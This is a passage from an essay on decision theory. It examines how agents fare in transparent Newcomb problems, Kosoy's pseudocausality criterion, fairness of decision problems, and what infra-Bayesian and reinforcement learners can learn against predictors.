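If a contradiction has infinite value, the score of policy 1/2 is $1,000,000 for every positive ε and $1,000 when ε is zero. The agent would trust an Omega who errs once in a trillion trillion games, the error rate of the predictor in MacAskill's bomb case, but not one who never errs. The agent could never gather enough experience to tell the two apart, so the correct choice depends entirely on its prior certainty that ε is not zero. Without surmeasures, even knowing that ε is positive may not be enough, unless the agent also knows a minimum for ε, such as one error in a billion games.

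With a finite value, the score of 1/2 in any game of fixed length approaches that of 2/2 without a jump as Omega improves. But the description then fails in practice well before ε reaches zero. Over 1,000 rounds, 1/2 has a worst-case loss of 0.037 if Omega errs once in a hundred games, 0.998 if it errs once in a million, and 0.999 if it never errs. In the second case, the advantage of 1/2 over 2/2 is only about $1,000 per round, although the true difference is nearly $1 million. For a fixed ε, the loss falls to its true value as the game gets longer, but for a fixed length, it rises to 0.999 as ε shrinks. An agent that will play far fewer than 1/ε rounds may therefore handle a fallible Omega almost as badly as a perfect one.

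The direction of the errors also matters. Suppose Omega never fills the box for an agent it expects to take both, but in 1% of games it leaves the box empty for an agent it expects to take one. An agent that Omega wrongly expects to take both never sees a full box, so it can never show that the prediction was wrong. Policy 1/2 actually earns $990,010 on average, but it scores $1,000, the same as 2/2, however many rounds the agent plays and whatever a contradiction is worth. Arbital's account of Omega's record, in which only people who found an empty box complain, fits this pattern. Another example is a cautious driver who sometimes abandons honest men but never rescues a cheat.

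The calculation for many rounds assumes that Omega's errors are independent. A real predictor might instead misread a certain agent in every round or in none. Suppose that when Omega expects an agent to take both boxes, there is a probability ε that it fills the box in every round, and otherwise it never fills it. A false prediction that survives the first round will then survive all the others. Unless ε is above 0.999, the worst-case loss is (1 − ε)β for both 1/2 and 2/2 after any number of rounds, so the tie never breaks if the reward for contradictions is finite.

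## Whether an agent should be expected to succeed against a perfect predictor

An agent using the pseudocausal description can lose nearly a million dollars to an Omega that never errs. This loss counts against the agent's decision theory only if the problem is a fair test of it. We could treat the loss as a flaw in the description and use one of the repairs above. Kosoy has instead leaned towards the view that perhaps we shouldn't expect agents to succeed in this problem at all, though she admits this is debatable.

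### Fair and unfair problems

Yudkowsky illustrates unfairness with an agent that always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet. Suppose an eccentric reads every agent's code and gives a million dollars to those that decide this way. An agent that compares payoffs gets nothing, even if it chooses the same option. This is no reason to think rational agents should decide alphabetically. So if we judge decision theories by their results, we need a criterion of *fairness* to determine which problems count.

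Yudkowsky classifies problems by what the payoff may depend on. In an *action-determined* problem, the payoff depends only on what the agent physically does. In a *decision-determined* problem, it may also depend on what the agent decides or would decide, for example because somebody predicted the decision, but not on how the agent reaches that decision. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined because Omega rewards every agent it expects to take one box, including one that simply picks whichever option comes first alphabetically. The eccentric's offer belongs to neither class because it depends on the agent's method.

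In transparent Newcomb, the payoff can depend on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. The widest criterion considered here allows this, because a problem is fair under it if the payoff depends only on the agent's policy. This criterion suits updateless decision theory, whose agents choose a whole policy and can therefore adapt to any such problem.

But some problems that meet this criterion still seem unreasonable. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment called IgnoreRewards, which keeps a copy of the agent. At each step it uses the copy to compute what the agent would do if all its past rewards had been zero, and rewards the agent for doing the same. The payoff depends only on the policy, yet the environment penalises agents for learning from their rewards.

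We could also evaluate decision theories without a notion of fairness. A participant in an online discussion suggested looking for the theory that makes the best trade-offs across the problems we expect agents to face. If one theory does well on some problems and a second does well on the rest, an agent could work out which kind of problem it faces and use the appropriate theory. The agent would have to be able to tell the problems apart, and Kosoy's argument is also about this ability.

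### Kosoy's argument from learning

Kosoy thinks the fairness criterion should include pseudocausality. An agent that learns must give up a hypothesis when it observes something the hypothesis rules out, and must then act on its remaining hypotheses. But an updateless agent is supposed to follow the policy that is best under the original hypothesis, even after such an observation. Kosoy concludes that an agent cannot do both. If the hypothesis only makes the observation unlikely, the agent can keep the hypothesis and follow its policy.

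Kosoy's argument responds to Scott Garrabrant, who sees a tension between Bayesian updating and *reflective consistency*. An agent is reflectively consistent if it never wants to replace its own way of deciding. Garrabrant would give up Bayesian updating. Kosoy agrees that agents should partly give it up, as infra-Bayesian agents do when they keep a constant for situations that did not arise. But she considers learning so important that she would give up reflective consistency instead in problems that are not pseudocausal.

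#### An agent that finds Box B empty

Kosoy does not work through the two observations in transparent Newcomb, but we can with the acausal description. Suppose the agent again assigns 99% probability to Omega being errorless and 1% to the hypothesis that somebody filled Box B without considering the agent.

Suppose the agent follows policy 1/2 and finds the box empty. If Omega never errs, an agent who would take one box on seeing the million cannot find the box empty. After the update, the Omega hypothesis adds 0.99 × $1,000,000 to the score of either action, so the choice depends only on the other hypothesis. The combined score is $993,007 for taking both boxes and $993,000 for taking one.

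The agent takes both boxes, as policy 1/2 prescribes. The update has already had the effect Kosoy asks for, since the refuted hypothesis no longer influences the choice, so learning and updateless choice do not conflict here.

#### An agent that finds Box B full

The Omega hypothesis predicts a full box for an agent who takes only that box, so seeing a full box does not refute it. The hypothesis rules out a full box only for an agent who then takes both boxes. How should such an agent value taking both?

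The acausal description gives taking both boxes the low score of policy 2/2, so the agent takes one. But on a strict reading of Kosoy's principle, the agent should value taking both using its other hypothesis, because the Omega hypothesis is false if the agent takes both. The million is in plain view, so taking both is worth $1,001,000. The agent therefore takes both, like the evidential agent who concludes that Omega has made its first mistake, and Omega, foreseeing this, leaves the million out of the box.

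The principle and the updateless policy conflict here. The conflict disappears if Omega has a small probability ε of filling the box by accident. An agent who sees a full box and takes both has then observed a rare but possible event, so it can keep the hypothesis and weight this case by its small probability. If ε = 0.01, taking both has an expected value of $11,000 under the hypothesis, far below the $1,000,000 for taking one.

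However, the strict reading makes the value of taking both boxes jump when ε reaches zero. As ε shrinks, the value under the Omega hypothesis approaches $1,000. At zero, the agent discards the hypothesis and the value becomes $1,001,000. Kosoy objects to surmeasures because they make choices depend discontinuously on probabilities, and the same objection applies here. The pseudocausal description with a finite reward for contradictions has no such jump, but only because the advantage of taking one box shrinks to nothing as ε approaches zero.

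#### Pseudocausality as a test of fairness

The two definitions of pseudocausality also classify some problems oddly. The 2025 definition accepts the empty-box rule when Box B may contain a prize and rejects it when the box may contain a debt. It seems strange that changing the contents of the box should make a predictor unfair. The 2020 condition ignores payoffs, but it excludes even problems that the agent handles well, such as ordinary blackmail.

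A defender of causal decision theory could also ask why Kosoy may exclude transparent Newcomb when others may not exclude Newcomb's original problem. Her answer has to be that agents can learn to succeed in the original problem but not in the transparent one. Her argument therefore depends on whether such learning is impossible in transparent Newcomb.

### Does learning rule out success?

The critic of the Nirvana trick replied that he expects more of learning agents, and that they should learn to solve such problems despite the difficulties. Kosoy answered that there is probably a theorem showing this is impossible, but she offered this as a conjecture, without a proof. The later convergence theorem does not settle the conjecture, because it shows that pseudocausality is sufficient for success, not that it is necessary.

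No agent can learn in the following example, which is original and not a published result. Under the first hypothesis, a light is red on the first day, and every day afterwards Omega fills a box if and only if the agent would have taken one box had the light been green on the first day. Under the second, the light is green on the first day, and the agent receives a million dollars every day afterwards if and only if it takes both boxes on the first day. The best response to a green light on the first day is to take one box under the first hypothesis and both under the second. An agent has only one response to that light, so it does badly forever under one of the hypotheses.

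But the same difficulty can arise without a predictor, as when an agent must press one of two buttons, once, without knowing which leads to permanent ruin. Learning theorists call such choices *traps*, and traps prevent ordinary agents from learning too. To support Kosoy's view, a theorem would have to show that transparent Newcomb is impossible to learn even without traps.

#### Trying out whole policies

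Repeated transparent Newcomb has no traps if Omega makes a new prediction each round and considers only how the agent would act in that round. Suppose a learner chooses a policy at the start of each round and follows it whatever it sees. If it tries each of the four policies once, it earns $1,000,000 from 1/1, $1,000,000 from 1/2, nothing from 2/1 and $1,000 from 2/2. This is $1,999,000 less than it could have earned in those four rounds. If it then keeps to one of the two best policies, the loss averages $1,999 per round over 1,000 rounds and about $2 per round over a million.

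This learner needs no theory about predictors to succeed against an Omega that never errs. Its approach also fits the framework of *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, where an "action" may be a whole policy for one episode and the observation may be everything that happens in that episode. We can then describe transparent Newcomb by pairing each policy with its outcome, which does not require pseudocausality.

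Kosoy has noted that when time is divided into episodes and nothing carries over between them, a simple algorithm can learn by treating each of finitely many hypotheses as an option to try. But she thinks blind trial and error misses the point, because a learner should exploit regularities in the world. With two actions in each of twenty situations, there are more than a million policies to try, but a learner that understood how Omega works could go straight to a good one.

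The learner also has to carry out its policy without reconsidering. If it stopped in front of the million and discarded the Omega hypothesis when valuing the second box, it would take both, and Omega would predict this. Succeeding therefore conflicts with reconsidering within a round, but the learner can still revise its hypotheses between rounds. In a life without clear rounds, this distinction is harder to draw, and Kosoy's conjecture may be more plausible. She does not think literal repetition is essential, as long as the agent accumulates enough information to infer what game it is playing.

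### Learners that value actions

Most reinforcement learners estimate the value of each action rather than choosing a whole policy. As we saw, if such a learner's estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a policy in which every action is best given that policy. Bell and colleagues call such a policy *strongly ratifiable*. We can apply their result to transparent boxes, which they do not discuss.

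Suppose the learner takes one box with probability p when it sees a full Box B, and Omega fills the box with the same probability. It always takes both when the box is empty. Its average payoff is

p × [p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000] + (1 − p) × $1,000
= $1,000 + $1,000,000p − $1,000p².

This is $1,000,000 when p is 1, about $500,750 when p is ½, and $1,000 when p is 0. But whenever the learner sees a full box, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more than taking only the full one. It therefore takes both more and more often, and each reduction of p by 0.1 costs it roughly $100,000 per round. It cannot settle on any p above zero, because it would keep seeing full boxes when taking both was better, so if it settles on anything, it settles on 2/2.

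A learner that stops exploring might do better. If it no longer tries taking both boxes when Box B is full, its estimate for that action may stay wrong. For such learners, Bell and colleagues prove only the weaker condition that all the actions the policy still takes in a situation must be equally good. Every deterministic policy, including 1/2, meets this condition. The learner could therefore keep getting the million by luck, because it never learned that taking both boxes would yield $1,000 more.

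Some learners never settle on a policy. In *Death in Damascus*, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death goes to the one where he expects to find the traveller. In Bell and colleagues' version, meeting Death is worth 0 and avoiding him is worth 10. Death can predict the traveller's policy but not the outcome of a random choice, so the best policy is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner takes the action that currently looks best, apart from occasional exploration, so it never chooses evenly between the cities. It therefore cannot converge to that policy, which is the only strongly ratifiable one.

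These results concern learners that assign values to actions. Bell and colleagues note that other researchers have studied learners that assign values to policies, and that these usually converge to the policy with the highest expected payoff among those they consider. They also mention methods that learn to predict a policy's payoff from its description. These methods could in principle avoid the problem and might need fewer trials than testing each policy separately, but Bell and colleagues leave open how practical they are.

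### What infra-Bayesian learners can guarantee

Kosoy's proposal would be more persuasive if infra-Bayesian agents could efficiently learn the problems that remain after we exclude transparent Newcomb. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) makes some progress on this. It gives an algorithm for repeated choices where each action leads to a set of possible distributions, and proves upper and lower bounds on regret.

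*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* improves the bounds for two kinds of problem. In one, the agent moves between a finite number of states in each episode, and an adversary chooses from a set of distributions at each step. The earlier bound on total regret after T episodes grows roughly as T^(2/3), while the new bound grows roughly as √T. Under the new bound, halving the average regret per episode takes about four times as many episodes, rather than eight times as many. However, the algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether a fast algorithm can match its bound.

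Here too, regret is the shortfall from the best guaranteed payoff. A more demanding standard would compare the agent with the best policy in hindsight, but in some of these problems, regret by that standard must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. In transparent Newcomb, the best guaranteed payoff under the pseudocausal description is $1,000, so an agent can have no regret by the first standard without getting the million.

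*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests an implemented agent on the original Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α, the predictor expects one box with probability

q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The average payoff is 10q + (1 − p), which increases with p if α is greater than 0.55. The agent takes one box above this accuracy and both below it, as it should. But it receives the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn. The experiment shows that the agent plans correctly once it has the right model.

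In another experiment, the agent does learn. It chooses between two options, and in "risky" worlds the option that usually gives the higher reward can lose 1,000. When 99% of worlds are risky but a Bayesian agent expects only 1% to be, that agent has a median regret of about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds are safe and the Bayesian agent knows this, its median regret is 0.4, compared with 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. Worst-case evaluation protects the agent from a bad prior but increases its regret when the prior is good. The infra-Bayesian agent's total regret in these experiments still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so its average regret does not approach zero, and it is not yet the efficient learner that Kosoy's argument requires.

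### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy later corrected part of her argument after her husband pointed out that it misrepresented *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a variant of the theory that she also developed with Appel. She now thinks that in a straightforward version of repeated transparent Newcomb, a physicalist agent would take one box, even if Omega never errs. Pseudocausality is therefore not quite the right fairness criterion for such agents.

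The hypotheses considered so far describe what an agent will observe after each action. Kosoy described the physicalist alternative in a conversation with Filan on the AXRP podcast, in the episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. A physicalist hypothesis describes the whole universe from the outside, including the agent. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places where the universe runs it. The agent can expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there.

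Kosoy does not explain why this agent takes one box, but the role of computations suggests a reason. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by running the agent's code on a full box. This run is part of the universe, so a hypothesis must include its output. If the code takes one box when given a full box, a universe in which Omega runs it correctly and gets "both boxes" is contradictory. The code has already responded to a full box inside Omega's calculation, so a false prediction would be exposed even if the real agent never saw the million.

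In the interview, Kosoy did not expect physicalism to add much to the study of agents that read each other's code, because infra-Bayesianism can already handle predictors. Physicalism does seem to make a difference in Transparent Newcomb, but she gives two examples in which a physicalist agent might still depart from updateless choice.

#### A button the agent did not press

In the first example, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays ordinary Newcomb with a closed box. Omega fills Box B if and only if the agent would take one box both after pressing A and after pressing B. The agent may not randomise.

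An updateless agent takes one box after either button and gets $1,000,000. Now consider a physicalist agent that intends to press A. According to Kosoy, it might regard an agent that pressed B as "not really me" and therefore as unpredictable. We can add payoffs to show what follows if it prepares for the worst:

| Choice after pressing A | If the agent that pressed B would take one box | If the agent that pressed B would take both | Worst case |
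|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Its code never presses B, so there may be no fact about what "it" would do after pressing B. The ban on randomising matters because an agent with some chance of pressing each button would have a well-defined response to both. The pseudocausal description gives the same worst cases, because an agent that presses A cannot disprove a false prediction about what it would do after pressing B.

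This example also goes further than the problems Bell and colleagues study. According to *Extending Environments*, those problems may depend on what the agent would do if only its latest observation were different. Transparent Newcomb fits this description, but in this example Omega considers a different earlier action.

#### A light that is never green

In the second example, the agent sees a green or red light, presses A or B, and then plays Newcomb with a closed box. The light is always red, but Omega fills Box B if and only if the agent would take one box after seeing green and pressing A, or would take one box after seeing green and pressing B.

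Because either response is enough, the agent does not have to worry about the button it wouldn't press. It needs only to take one box after green and the button it would actually choose. The payoffs are:

| Choice after green | Choice after red | Payoff when the light is red |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes after either button | One box | $0 |
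| Both boxes after either button | Both boxes | $1,000 |

An updateless agent would take one box after green, so it can take both after red and get $1,001,000. A physicalist agent that remembered seeing green would conclude that its assumptions about the world were wrong, and might then take both boxes. Omega predicts this, so the agent gets only $1,000 when the light is red.

Kosoy's argument from learning applies much more directly here than in transparent Newcomb, where a full Box B is impossible only for agents who would take both boxes. A green light is impossible whatever the agent would do, so if the light turns green, the hypothesis is false, and the agent has no obvious reason to keep following the policy that was best under it.

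Kosoy says there may be room for a fairness criterion between pseudocausality and the criterion that suits updateless theory. Her examples suggest that it could count transparent Newcomb as fair while excluding problems that depend on how the agent would respond to observations the hypothesis rules out for every policy, or on what it would do after an action it would never take.

Excluding the green light is still costly by updateless standards. Suppose the agent thinks the light might sometimes be green after all, and that Box B's contents would then not depend on its policy. Planning to take one box after green would lose at most $1,000 in that case, and would gain $1,000,000 if the original hypothesis is true. The plan is therefore worthwhile unless the agent gives the original hypothesis a probability below about 0.1%.

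In a repeated game, an agent could learn Omega's rule without seeing a green light, by changing what it plans to do if the light is green and checking whether Box B was full. But Omega responds to what the agent would actually do, so an agent that would abandon every such plan as soon as the light turned green could not perform this experiment.
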